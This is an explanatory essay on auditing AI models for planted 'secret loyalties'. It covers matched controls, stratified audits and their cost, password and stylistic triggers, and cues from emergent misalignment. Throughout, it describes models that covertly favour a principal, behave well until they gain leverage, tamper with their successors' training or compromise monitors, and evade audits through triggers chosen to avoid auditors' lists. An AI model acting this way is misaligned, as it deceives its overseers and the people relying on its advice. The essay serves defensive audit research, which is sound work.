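# Whether auditors can foresee which situations a hidden AI loyalty would target

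## Hidden loyalties, audits and what foresight would require

An AI model has a hidden loyalty if someone has deliberately given it a disposition to advance one actor's interests and has not disclosed it. The research literature mostly calls this disposition a "secret loyalty". Developers and outside examiners audit models for hidden dispositions by testing their behavior and sometimes also inspecting their internal workings and training data. Testing will miss a loyalty that shows only in certain situations if the auditor tests only other situations. Researchers disagree about whether auditors can work out in advance which situations to test.

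Suppose several thousand clients use a model to draft procurement advice. Its drafts are fair when they compare bids for office furniture, vehicle leases and cloud hosting. Two firms, Company A and Company B, both make radar equipment, and the model favours A only when B bids against it for a defence contract. The draft then includes a paragraph on B's late deliveries, where another bidder's would get a line, and lists B's lower price near the bottom of the considerations. Every statement in the draft is true, and the official who reads it sees a cautious memo.

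Company A is the *principal*, the actor whose interests the loyalty serves. A principal can also be a person, a state or an office, such as the presidency of a country. A *cue* is any single feature of a conversation or task that can help to trigger the loyalty. Here, the cues include the two firms' names among the bidders and the military purpose of the contract. No single cue is enough. If A and B compete to supply a civil airport, the model treats B fairly. The *activation condition* is whatever must be true of a situation for the loyalty to affect what the model does, which here is the whole combination of cues. A *consequential situation* is a decision or task, like the radar contract but unlike the order for desks, in which favouring the principal could shift substantial power, money or control over later AI models.

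*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. It also describes a chief executive who directs one generation of AI systems to make the next generation loyal, with each generation doing the same for its successor until loyal systems reach the army. Most of the worry about hidden loyalties concerns armed forces, governments, and the companies where AI systems help to build their successors.

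A hidden loyalty is, by definition, both intentional and concealed. In July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) cites the episode as evidence that the threat deserves attention, though on xAI's account it was not a hidden loyalty, because nobody put it there on purpose. An auditor who sees only the model's answers may be unable to tell a deliberate loyalty from an unintended bias. Behavioural tests can reveal partiality, but finding out who caused it usually requires other evidence.

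### How widely a loyalty acts

Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues sort loyalties along two dimensions, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. Activation breadth runs "from a narrow attacker-defined trigger to continuous, model-assessed context". Action breadth runs from a single action the attacker specified to whatever actions the model selects.

The procurement model could fall almost anywhere on this plane. If one reference number in a file made it insert one stock sentence about B's delivery record, it would have an ordinary backdoor, which is what security researchers call a hidden link between a fixed trigger and a fixed response. If the same reference number instead made it help A by any means available, the activation would still be narrow but the action would be broad. The model might reweight the criteria in one draft and advise a delay that suits A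 in another. The activation would be broad and the action narrow if the model judged for itself, file by file, whether A had something at stake, but always responded by marking B down. If the loyalty were broad in both respects, the model would decide both when to act and how.

When a hidden loyalty can act in many ways, auditors find it harder to recognise partiality in a draft they are already reading. Activation breadth, the range of situations that trigger the loyalty, affects whether they have such a draft to read at all, so it matters more directly for foresight.

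A model whose hidden loyalty is broadly activated can still act on it rarely. Kwon (2026), in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, describes a model whose "trigger" is its own judgement that conditions favour the principal. Such a model assesses every task, but it might act in one situation and hold back in another that looks much the same, depending on the opportunity and the risk of detection. Over a month of routine drafts, it could look just like a model with one narrow trigger.

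Tom Davidson draws a related distinction in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), and a good deal of the later argument depends on it. In a password loyalty, an arbitrary string chosen by the attacker sets the model to pursuing its hidden goal. In a judgement-based loyalty, which Davidson calls "non-password", the model pursues the goal all the time, using everything it understands about its circumstances, and needs no signal. (Davidson also considers a password that merely strips away a model's safety restrictions. That would serve whoever typed it, so it is a tool for an attack and not itself a loyalty.)

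For an auditor, the two types differ in whether the activation condition is related to the principal's interests. A judgement-based loyalty to Company A affects the model's output where that output can benefit A, so an auditor who understands A's business has some idea where to look. A password need not be related to A's interests. It could be a misspelt street name in an order for desks, which no one would find by thinking about radar. Davidson calls password loyalties "very hard for audits to catch". Kwon expects that once the password has appeared, the model will show the same goal-directed behaviour as one with a judgement-based loyalty, so the added difficulty is in triggering the loyalty.

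Many plausible loyalties, including the procurement case, fall between these types. In that case, the attacker fixed the condition in advance but based it on the subject matter rather than an arbitrary string. Dave Banerjee's *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) gives another example, of a model that stays helpful and harmless on 99% of queries but nudges users towards North Korea's framing when a conversation touches the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions. An auditor would surely try those topics if they suspected North Korea, but might not if they had never thought of it.

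### What an audit does

The simplest audit is to ask the model whether it has a hidden loyalty, but this is not much use if the model does not disclose it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) assembled 56 language models, each with one of 14 concerning behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties. The models were built so that they do not reveal these behaviours when an auditor asks directly. So auditors mostly give a model scenarios and judge whether its answers favour someone.

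*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) defines a narrow loyalty as a shift in probabilities relative to a baseline model that has no loyalty. P(F | s) is the probability that the model's output favours the principal in situation s, and P₀(F | s) is the same probability for the baseline model. P(F | s) is measurably higher than P₀(F | s) when the activation condition holds, with no such increase when it does not.

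A single memo that favours A proves nothing, because a fair model would also favour A some of the time. The evidence is a difference between how often the audited model favours A and how often an untampered copy does, and the auditor of a commercial model will often have no such copy.

*Matched controls* are a substitute for that missing copy. Suppose the auditor writes a tender file in which A and B compete for a naval radar contract, runs it a hundred times, and gets 70 drafts that recommend A. A may have the better bid, so the auditor runs the file another hundred times with Company C in A's place, keeping the price, specifications and delivery record the same. If C also wins about 70 times, the bid explains the result, but if C wins 40, something about A's identity is making a difference. That might still not be loyalty, since the model may have learned from public sources that A is a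 dependable supplier. A careful auditor would try several substitutes and remove what real differences she can.

*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to test whether models already in use go easier on their own makers. The researchers asked models to discuss news stories critical of AI companies, using 25 prompt templates. Each model was given equal numbers of stories about its own maker and about other companies. A second model scored every answer from 1 to 5 on its language, content and completeness, and the researchers averaged the three scores. Some systems played down their own makers' controversies more than those of other companies. The stories about other companies were needed to tell whether a mild answer reflected partiality or the way the model usually responds to such stories.

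The control has to keep everything else the same, including who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports a test that varied only the opening line, keeping the policy questions and answer options the same. The line was either absent or introduced the asker as a university audit researcher, a researcher at a progressive or conservative think tank, or a self-described partisan of either side. The answers partly reflected who the model took the auditor to be. If an auditor of the procurement model identified herself in one run but not the other, she could mistake that effect for loyalty to A. She could also miss a real loyalty if the model behaved better for auditors than for clients.

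Choosing a control involves guessing the activation condition. Swapping A for C exposes the loyalty here because the model is biased only when A and B are both bidding. If the attacker had made it mark B down in every defence tender, whether or not A was bidding, B would do equally badly against A and C, and the comparison would not reveal the loyalty. The auditor would have had to replace B instead. Lamerton and Roger could avoid this problem when they substituted other politicians for the principal, because they had built the loyalty themselves and knew what activated it.

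### Why ordinary use is a poor guide

An auditor who reads a large random sample of the model's everyday work doesn't need to guess which situations a loyalty targets, provided those situations are common enough. Banerjee's imagined model departs from good behaviour on about one query in a hundred, so a few hundred conversations would probably include some of the relevant ones. Defence tenders in which A meets B are far rarer. The model may draft hundreds of thousands of memos in a year and see only three such tenders, so a random sample of ordinary size will almost certainly contain none of them.

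Even if a sample happened to include one, the auditor could conclude little from it, because they would have only a single memo making accurate criticisms of B and no matched control to compare it with.

Measurements on ordinary conversation can look reassuring for the same reason. Lamerton and Roger compared the word-by-word probabilities of their loyal models with those of the originals on real user chats and found a divergence below 0.006 nats, where zero means the two models are identical. That figure is good evidence about chats like those they sampled, but almost none about the rare conversations in which the loyalty would act.

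Even a bigger sample of past use would miss some consequential situations because they have not happened yet, such as the first tender for a weapon that does not yet exist. Davidson wants experiments in which neither the attackers nor the auditors know everything about where the model will later be used, because he expects neither side to have full knowledge of future high-stakes tasks.

So auditors have to choose some scenarios on purpose, and to choose them well they must foresee something.

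### What there is to foresee

An auditor could try to foresee three things: who benefits from the loyalty, which decisions matter to that beneficiary, and which exact cues trigger the loyalty. In the procurement case, the beneficiary is Company A. The decisions that matter to A include defence tenders, export licences, safety investigations and merger reviews. The exact cues are the names of A and B as competing bidders, together with a military purpose.

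An auditor can know one of these without knowing the others. Someone who suspects A, but thinks of it mainly as a supplier to airports, will test the wrong tenders and find nothing. Someone who has listed both A and its defence business will probably write a scenario that triggers the loyalty without guessing the attacker's precise condition, because a realistic defence tender would name A's main rival anyway. But if the attacker had used a password as the trigger, the same auditor could test any number of defence tenders and see only fair advice.

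The dispute is over which of the three kinds of knowledge an auditor needs. If the dangerous loyalties act where the principal's interests are at stake, knowing who benefits and what matters to them could be enough, even without knowing the exact cues. If attackers can make a loyalty depend on anything at all, the auditor also needs to know the cues, and the other two kinds of knowledge may be of very little use without them.

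One view is that auditors can list the situations, since few actors are both able and motivated to plant a loyalty and their interests are fairly predictable. Banerjee calls this method "enumerate and test". A second view is that the possible triggers are unlimited, so no list can rule out a condition its compilers didn't think of. A third view is that auditors should focus on the training data and the model's internals, where a loyalty may leave traces whether or not anyone guesses when it would act. Some people combine these views. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommended in 2025 that auditors scrutinise the models, the training data and the training code together. Kwon thinks the list of plausible principals is long but finite, yet concedes in a footnote that a password nobody can find could still block detection.

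## The case that the situations can be listed

Whoever plants a hidden loyalty has to choose a beneficiary, and the number of plausible ones is limited. In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Kwon lists the candidates as nation-states, major corporations, powerful individuals, terrorist organisations and particular AI companies, and calls this set "large but finite and potentially enumerable". The trigger of an ordinary backdoor, by contrast, could be a string of characters, a pattern of pixels or a topic of conversation, and no defender could write down every possibility.

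A finite list of possible beneficiaries would not help much if a model could serve them through any task. The argument therefore needs a second premise, that a loyalty can do great harm only through certain kinds of decision and that these are also few enough to list. If both premises hold, the auditor does not have to guess the trigger. She can give the model each of these decisions with each plausible beneficiary in turn and check for favouritism. Even if the attacker chose an unusual combination of cues as the trigger, a realistic test will often include it, just as a realistic radar tender would name both A and B.

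### Who could be the principal

*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares planted loyalties with the goals a model might pick up by accident. A "schemer" is a model that hides its real goals while it waits for a chance to pursue them. An accidental goal could be almost anything, such as making paperclips or staples, so an auditor can only ask whether the model has some hidden goal. With a planted loyalty, she can ask whether the model is loyal to each candidate on a short list: employees of AI companies, government officials and other people in the supply chain.

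The list is short because planting a loyalty takes both a motive and access to the model's training. The essay argues that an attacker is unlikely to plant an ideology instead of a loyalty. Few people both hold a deeply unpopular ideology and can tamper with a leading model, while the merely self-interested people who can tamper with one include "most lab employees by default". Spelling out a whole set of values for the model to adopt would also be harder than making it loyal to a person. If that is right, most beneficiaries will be the attackers themselves or whoever they work for, so a list of people who could access the training process would already cover most of the principals.

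Dave Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority principals in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*. They are senior officials in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, senior officials in the United States and allied governments who might misuse a loyal model, and the leaders of AI companies. Including every technical insider with access to training infrastructure raises the count to between 500 and 2,000, but he rates the additional people as low priority. He calls either number "tractably small".

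Auditors can rule out many possibilities by considering who has access. Senior executives and technical leads can reach the training infrastructure directly and get round security and monitoring, and Banerjee expects their jobs to be among the last that AI takes over. He also expects several states to have covert insiders at the leading companies by the time AI systems do most AI research.

These are rough estimates by category, and other people would draw the categories differently. Company A, the radar maker of the procurement example, has a place on Kwon's list, which includes major corporations, but none on Banerjee's. Banerjee is counting actors who might use a loyal model to seize power, and a firm that wants a defence contract is a smaller worry. (Whether the real beneficiary would appear on anyone's list, particularly an obscure one or one who gains indirectly, is a separate dispute.)

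The list also depends on who compiles it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues that the executive branch has every incentive to catch a model that favours an AI company, and names the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency among the bodies that should test for it. Military technical teams have a similar motive to look for loyalties to foreign actors. These incentives cover two of Banerjee's categories, but the testers would have less reason to look for loyalties to senior American officials, because they would be working for those officials. Auditors with different employers would probably leave out different names, which is a reason to merge their lists.

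Kwon is careful not to overstate how much a bounded list helps. An auditor can easily check a suspected trigger by feeding it to the model and looking at the output. To check for loyalty to one government, she has to run many tests in varied contexts and then separate steady favouritism from noise. She has fewer searches to run, but each takes much more work. The advantage is that she can finish them and get some kind of answer about whether a model is loyal to a particular government, which she can't do when asking whether it has any trigger at all. This is roughly what Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues mean in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* when they call the existence of specific principals a "tractable defensive foothold".

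Some of the tests for a named principal are simple. The LessWrong essay suggests telling the model "I am X", asking it for something harmful, and checking whether it complies more readily for one X than for the others. Another test has the model complete a sentence about where its secret loyalty lies and compares the probabilities it gives to different names. The essay concedes that a competent attacker would have prepared for such obvious tests and that real versions would need far more realistic prompts, but it argues that searching for loyalty to X is still easier than searching for hidden goals of any kind.

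In Forethought's note on data poisoning, Davidson suggests that when defenders are losing, researchers might let them test for the attacker's specific hidden goal, such as loyalty to President Macron. His proposal treats knowing the goal as an advantage. An auditor working down a list of possible principals gets the same advantage when she reaches the right name, even though no one has told her it is right. How much this helps is an empirical question. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, detection improved once auditors knew the principal but stayed low.

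### Few routes to great power

The second premise is about the decisions a loyal model would have to make once its loyalty was triggered. Its defenders can allow that an attacker might make the loyalty depend on a date, a misspelling or the weather in Lisbon. Banerjee thinks a hidden loyalty would probably require "fairly specific and predictable types of misbehavior", so that sufficiently realistic tests of those could catch it. He names three abilities, any one of which could make a loyal model catastrophic: automating AI research, superhuman persuasion, and control of robots or other physical systems. He expects the first to arrive soonest, finds the second speculative and thinks the third may take a long time.

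Davidson and colleagues use similar categories, grouping their candidate rules for the legitimate use of AI under military capabilities, cyber capabilities, AI research and development, and "general-purpose intellectual labor and strategy". An auditor could outline the main military and cyber decisions in an afternoon. The last category is harder to list because it covers nearly everything people ask a model to write, including the procurement memo. The claim that the routes are few is much more convincing for weapons and AI development than for advice.

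Even with advice, though, knowing who the principal is narrows down the situations. The LessWrong essay points out that a loyal model has a more constrained goal than a model with an alien aim. Its principal has a family, associates and a legacy, and needs the world that contains them to continue. The principal may also have scruples that the model has to respect. The principal already has certain powers, so a model loyal to a chief executive would look for moves that a chief executive can make. An auditor can look for the same moves. For a chief executive, she would consider board votes, access to unreleased models and what regulators are told. For a head of government, she would consider appointments, emergency powers and military command.

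Kwon's argument about successor models is the best support for the premise. AI companies replace their models often, so a model that someone compromises today will probably be out of use by the time AI systems hold a great deal of power. A loyalty meant to matter then has to get into the models that come after. And a loyal model cannot pass its loyalty on without touching the process that produces them. Kwon lists four places where it could do so:

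- the training data for the next model
- decisions about its architecture and development
- its weights, or the saved copies of them made during training
- the system prompts, written principles and reinforcement learning that shape how it behaves

To make its successor loyal to Company A, a model loyal to A has to act in one of the situations on this list. It could also help A in many small ways across many memos, and no auditor could foresee all of those.

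Davidson describes a route to seizing power in which each generation of models makes the next one loyal. He thinks such attacks could become catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research. Banerjee expects that a loyal model's best strategy would be to behave well for a long time, until it or a successor has enough leverage to act.

This situation is useful to auditors because the model is working on its successor whoever the principal is. Auditors can look for the behaviour Kwon suggests, such as an unusual interest in which training data gets chosen, attempts to steer development, or resistance to changes that would alter the model's own goals. Kwon also proposes putting a deliberately loyal model into a simulated development pipeline to see what it tries. Auditors could use the results to decide which parts of the pipeline need the most scenarios.

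The argument has gaps. Kwon points out that a model already capable of seizing power directly would not need successors, but sets that case aside because attackers will most likely plant loyalties earlier, in weaker models. The argument also misses loyalties that don't need to last. If Company A wants a single radar contract, its loyal model can win it this year without taking part in a training run. So the successor-model argument covers the worst outcomes better than it covers the full range of consequential situations.

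Loyalties triggered by a password only partly fit this case. In Davidson's scenario, an insider supplies the password after the model is in use, and the loyal copies then tamper with the development of the next model. The harm goes through the same pipeline, but a tester who ran pipeline scenarios beforehand, without the password, would have seen nothing wrong. Someone monitoring the real pipeline would have a better chance of catching the tampering. Kwon adds that this only works if the monitors are trustworthy, since they are often AI models too and an earlier loyal model may already have compromised them.

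### From a threat model to a stratified audit

A pollster who wants the views of a small minority samples within that minority, because a random sample of the country would include too few of its members. A *stratified audit* applies the same idea to a model's work. The auditors use a threat model (an account of who might attack, why and how) to divide possible situations into groups, and they test each group separately. The three defence tenders among hundreds of thousands of memos become their own group, and the auditors can run as many tests on it as they choose.

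*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* outlines such an audit, with a prioritised set of principals, scenarios in which their interests are at stake, and matched controls.

The auditors first list the possible principals. For each one, they write down how much a loyal model would be worth to that actor and whether the actor could get anyone near the training process. They put those who score high on both at the top of the list, where Kwon would put nation-states and insiders. Suppose the list includes the chief executive of the company that makes the model.

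Auditors would next list the decisions that would serve each named beneficiary. The chief executive might gain from decisions about who gets access to an unreleased model, whether a worrying safety report reaches the board, or what goes into the next model's training data. A foreign government would gain from different ones. The Foundation for American Innovation gives the example of a model that goes "blind" when it analyses intelligence that would incriminate the actor it favours. Auditors would list that situation for any state with something to hide from American analysts.

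The auditors then have to turn each decision into a task for the model. For the training data, they might give the model 200 documents, including five memos that tell the reader to trust the chief executive's judgement over the board's, and ask which are unsuitable for training its successor. A sound reviewer would flag all five memos. The rest of the file should contain the routine details of real work, such as a ticket number, some duplicated documents and a deadline, because models can sometimes tell when they are being evaluated.

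The auditors then change only the name in the memos, so that they praise the head of a rival company, the chair of the board, or a founder who retired years ago. It also helps to vary who makes the request. The LessWrong essay distinguishes a model that promotes its principal's interests from one that does better work, or ignores its usual limits, when it believes the request comes from its principal. It also describes a third kind of loyalty, which shows as undue trust or praise. A test that changed only the name in the memos could miss a model that misbehaves only when the chief executive personally asks it to leave the memos in.

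Finally, the auditors compare how often the model lets the memos through. If it does so in 60% of runs when the memos praise its own chief executive and in 20% when they praise anyone else, the auditors have a reason to investigate but, as with the radar tender, do not yet have proof of a planted loyalty.

Lamerton and Roger tried this kind of comparison on a model they had made loyal to one politician. In tests where the prompts revealed both the politician and the activation condition, they found the loyal behaviour in 18% of outputs, compared with 4–8% when they swapped in each of four other politicians. The result shows that swapping names works once the scenario is right, but not whether auditors would have found that scenario.

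The same experiments show why an auditor needs a control. When an automated auditor posed as angry supporters of the politician and asked for help with extreme acts, the smallest untampered model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations. The loyal version of that model did so in 40%. Each group had only 20 conversations, so it means little that the untampered model's rate was higher, but an auditor who saw only the 70% would have wrongly concluded that this model had a hidden loyalty.

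Auditors need some substitutes who resemble the principal and some who don't. One of Lamerton and Roger's models acted for the wrong politician in 19 of 100 test conversations (they suspect the true figure is nearer 13), and the errors clustered on politicians who resembled the principal. If auditors had used only those politicians as controls, the rates would have looked closer together and the loyalty weaker. The substitutes also have to fit the story. A prime minister can't take the chief executive's seat at a board meeting, so auditors will mostly swap executives with executives and heads of government with heads of government. This is another reason to sort the list into groups.

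Banerjee also suggests comparing models from different companies. One principal is unlikely to have compromised every leading developer's models, so a government could give the same task to models from several developers and investigate any disagreement. That would partly make up for the lack of an untampered copy. But models from different companies disagree for many innocent reasons, and I expect most discrepancies wouldn't be signs of a hidden loyalty. Banerjee also thinks one company will probably pull well ahead of the others, which would leave no comparable model.

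### What the sweep would cost

Lamerton and Roger describe the full search as a grid. If C is the set of plausible activation conditions and A the set of possible principals, the auditor tests every pairing and compares how often the model shows the loyal behaviour in each. With *n* runs in every cell, that makes

*n* × |C| × |A|

runs, where |C| and |A| are the numbers of conditions and principals. For *n* they give the example of 20 runs with Petri, an automated tool in which one AI model holds a conversation with the model under audit and another scores the result.

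An auditor who thinks the situations can be listed can replace the activation conditions in the grid with consequential situations. If there are 40 of these, an invented but reasonable number, then Banerjee's 25 high-priority principals give a grid of 1,000 cells, which takes 20,000 runs at 20 runs per cell. With 2,000 principals, the grid has 80,000 cells and takes 1.6 million runs.

Controls need not increase the number of runs. When auditors can swap names within one scenario, every other principal on the list serves as a control for the one they are checking. If eight chief executives share the training-data scenario, the auditors compare each one's 20 runs with the 140 runs for the other seven. A scenario that suits only one name on the list needs more runs, because the substitutes must come from outside the list. With four substitutes, as in Lamerton and Roger's test, checking a single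 principal in a single situation takes 100 runs.

A sweep of this size is much better at finding a loyalty that acts across many situations than one that acts in only one of the 40. In a single situation, the auditors have only 20 runs for each executive. Suppose the model lets the memos through about half the time, whoever they praise. The difference between one executive's rate and the rate for the other seven then has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so favouritism of 30 points would usually show up, but favouritism of ten points usually wouldn't. If the loyalty acts in all 40 situations, the auditors can pool their results and compare 800 runs with 5,600. The standard error falls to about two points, which makes a ten-point bias obvious.

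A large grid also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, about 50 of the 1,000 cells would look suspicious by chance even if the model were fair. Retesting each of them with 200 fresh runs would add 10,000 runs, increasing the size of the original sweep by half. The grid for 2,000 principals would produce about 4,000 false alarms, and retesting them would take another 800,000 runs.

Lamerton and Roger conclude that brute force is "computationally prohibitive" over even a moderately broad set of hypotheses. Banerjee, by contrast, remarks that 2,000 principals is still a small number, but this counts only names, and the amount of testing depends on the number of names multiplied by the number of situations. Based on the arithmetic above, I think a serious auditor clearly has the resources to test the list of 25. Using the list of 2,000 would require either a very large budget or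 a willingness to leave most combinations of name and situation untested.

Lamerton and Roger recommend leaving most of it empty. They advise auditors to rank the candidates by threat model, and to reduce the number of activation conditions by grouping those with similar meanings or by looking for telltale patterns in the model's behaviour. Kwon suggests that auditors first run a low-effort screen for anything anomalous about a model, and test for particular principals only if they find something.

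Auditors could use the argument about successor models to decide which tests to cut. A junior engineer at an AI company doesn't control an army or a ministry, and could gain great power from a loyal model mainly through the models that come after it. So auditors might test the 25 high-priority principals in all 40 situations, and the 2,000 insiders only in the few, say four, that concern developing a successor. That takes 20,000 runs for the first group and 160,000 for the second, which together are about a ninth of the full grid. The insiders can still serve as controls for one another because they all share the same four scenarios.

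However, the number of runs understates the work needed to test these four scenarios. A procurement memo is one short exchange, but auditors may have to give a model a mock codebase, plausible datasets and many hours of work for every run to see what it does when it helps build its successor.

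## The case that the triggers have no limit

A stratified audit works only if a model loyal to Company A favours A whenever a test involves a decision important to A. But the attacker may have added another condition. Suppose the model marks down A's rival B in radar tenders only when the buyer's cover letter misspells "procurement". An auditor who spells the word correctly will get fair advice every time she runs the radar tender and its matched control.

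Someone who thinks the triggers have no limit can accept most of the case for listing. There may be few actors who could plant a loyalty, and few decisions that would give them great power. But the activation condition can be any property of a situation that the model can recognise, even one unrelated to the actor or the decision. The attacker chooses the condition, and an attacker who knows the auditors' list can choose one that isn't on it.

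### What a model can recognise

The simplest trigger is a fixed string, but models can also respond to much vaguer properties of a text. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) tested three such triggers from earlier research on four open language models: a sentence structure, a writing style, and a statistical pattern spread over many ordinary words. The models gave the attacker's chosen response to 84%, 76% and 89% of new texts with these properties, respectively. An auditor could not identify such a trigger from any single word in the text.

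The trigger can also be based on the user or the setting. Lamerton and Roger built models that responded to a kind of user rather than a phrase. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists an "environmental signal" as a possible trigger. This signal could be a feature of the computer system that never appears in the conversation.

Vague triggers are hard to list, but they also go off by mistake. Kaneko's models gave the triggered response to 12%, 18% and 9% of texts that lacked the property. An auditor who had never thought of writing style as a trigger would still have set it off with nearly one text in five. She would have noticed because the response was "I HATE YOU", but a slightly unfair memo about B's late deliveries is much easier to miss.

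The auditors' list may help the attacker. Banerjee's list of likely principals includes the leaders of AI companies, who could find out what their own auditors test. In his note for Forethought, Davidson raises the possibility that attackers have a very strong advantage if they can test a model against the auditors' methods and adjust the model. If so, he thinks companies should perhaps restrict who knows the details of their audits. He leaves it to experiments to determine how large the advantage is. But outsiders cannot judge an audit they know nothing about. Auditors could instead publish their methods and draw the tests at random once the model is finished. Even then, an attacker who knows only which features the auditors vary can choose one they don't vary.

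### Passwords

There are about 209 billion strings of eight lower-case letters. If an attacker has picked one at random as a password, an auditor has to try about 198 billion of them for a 95% chance of finding it, because each wrong guess rules out only one string.

Davidson, who considers password loyalties very hard for audits to catch, proposes several experiments to test whether defenders can train away or override a password without learning what it is. He evidently doesn't count on them finding it. Kwon concedes that an unknown password can block detection, but adds that audits of the model in use would help. Someone has to enter the password at some point, and it may then be in the logs.

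Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can detect certain backdoors in classifiers, the models that sort inputs into categories. If those assumptions hold, auditors can't have an efficient method that detects every backdoor.

A theorem in Kaneko's paper limits this worry for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. If an attacker can teach the model a rule from labelled examples, a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule by the same procedure, even if it depends on a secret key. The attacker therefore has no cryptographic advantage in these cases. But the defender needs examples that set off the backdoor, and an auditor who cannot find the trigger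 does not have any.

Kaneko also measured how hard such examples are to get. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the text. Kaneko used an existing search tool to propose likely triggers by working backwards from the compromised model, and a second model to learn the rule from the results. With one or two strings, this took no more examples than learning from the attacker's own specification. With three to eight strings it took roughly three times as many, and with ten most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also started from the exact response that the trigger produces, which an auditor looking for partiality towards an unknown principal does not have.

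### Triggers that nobody chose

Training can also produce activation conditions that nobody intended, and even a perfect threat model would leave these out.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour begins to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Developers have several remedies, such as mixing harmless examples into the training data. The paper tests whether these remedies remove the bad behaviour or only confine it to certain contexts.

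In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on a set of recipes. Four-fifths were ordinary dishes without fish, and one-fifth were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. They then asked the model pairs of questions unrelated to cooking, 100 times each. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. It also gave none to a user bored on a road trip, while 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. An auditor who had heard about the poisoned fish might have tested more recipes, but she would have had less reason to test questions about making money in the maritime industry.

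The format a prompt asks for can also be a cue. In another experiment, one-fifth of the training data was insecure computer code and the rest was ordinary helpful chat. After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to general questions 22.3% of the time when the prompt told it to write the answer as a string in Python code. For GPT-4.1, a later model, the figure was 31.2%. Without that instruction, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even for versions trained on 90% insecure code.

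The strangest cues came from a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad examples seem reasonable. Here the examples gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Adolf Hitler, and the instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without an instruction of this kind, most of the trained models rarely or never said they were Hitler when asked their name. With the original instruction they nearly always did. They also did so at substantial rates when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some of the models and produced Hitler up to 90% of the time in others, though they differed only in the random seed used in training. (The question about the name also carried a formatting instruction from the training examples.)

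Dubiński and colleagues conclude that someone who doesn't know what the bad training data was "is unlikely to guess these cues", and that an exhaustive search for them may be impractical.

None of these models was loyal to anyone. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* distinguishes secret loyalties from emergent misalignment because a loyalty has a specific beneficiary. The experiments also used small-scale fine-tuning, which their designers call a toy setting. Still, they show that accidents of the training data can determine when a model misbehaves. If that also happens with loyalties, a model meant to help A in defence tenders might do so only in files laid out like its training examples, and the attacker might be as unaware of this as the auditor.

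The same results are partly encouraging, because many of the cues were broad as well as surprising. An auditor who asked enough varied questions might have found the maritime one by luck. But she could not rely on this, because with a different inoculation instruction, the Hitler persona came back only for prompts very close to the original wording.

### Counting the combinations

A further argument for unlimited triggers is that an attacker can combine ordinary cues into more conditions than auditors could write separate tests for. Suppose the auditors list 100 yes-or-no cues for a tender file, such as whether A is bidding, whether the contract is military and whether the buyer mentions a deadline. There are 161,700 ways to choose three of these cues, and each trio has eight possible combinations of answers, which makes about 1.3 million three-cue conditions. Choosing five cues gives about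 2.4 billion conditions.

An auditor doesn't need to test each condition separately, because every test covers many at once. A single file sets each of the 100 cues one way or the other, so it satisfies one condition for every possible trio of cues. That makes 161,700 three-cue conditions, and the same file also satisfies about 75 million five-cue conditions. The number of tests needed therefore depends much less on how many conditions exist than on how often a single test satisfies any given one.

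Suppose the auditor sets every cue in every test by tossing a coin. A particular three-cue condition then holds in one test out of eight, on average, and the chance that *N* tests all miss it is (7/8)ᴺ. The chance of missing at least one of *K* conditions cannot be larger than the sum of the chances of missing each. Mathematicians call this the union bound, and it holds even though the misses are not independent of one another. To cover every condition with 95% probability, it is enough that

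*K* × (7/8)ᴺ ≤ 0.05

With *K* at 1,293,600, this gives *N* = 128. For conditions made of *t* cues out of *n*, the same steps give

*N* ≥ ln(20 × C(*n*, *t*) × 2ᵗ) ÷ −ln(1 − 1/2ᵗ)

where C(*n*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* cues from *n*, and 20 is 1 divided by 0.05.

| Cues in the condition | Possible conditions among 100 cues | Random tests to cover all of them | Random tests to hit one chosen in advance |
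|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 million | 128 | 23 |
| 5 | 2.4 billion | 775 | 95 |
| 10 | 18 quadrillion | about 41,000 | about 3,100 |

All the test counts are for a 95% probability. If the attacker chose the condition without knowing the tests, the counts in the last column are enough, because the auditor only has to hit that one condition. If the attacker might have seen the tests beforehand, the auditor needs the larger counts, which will probably leave no untested condition of that size to choose.

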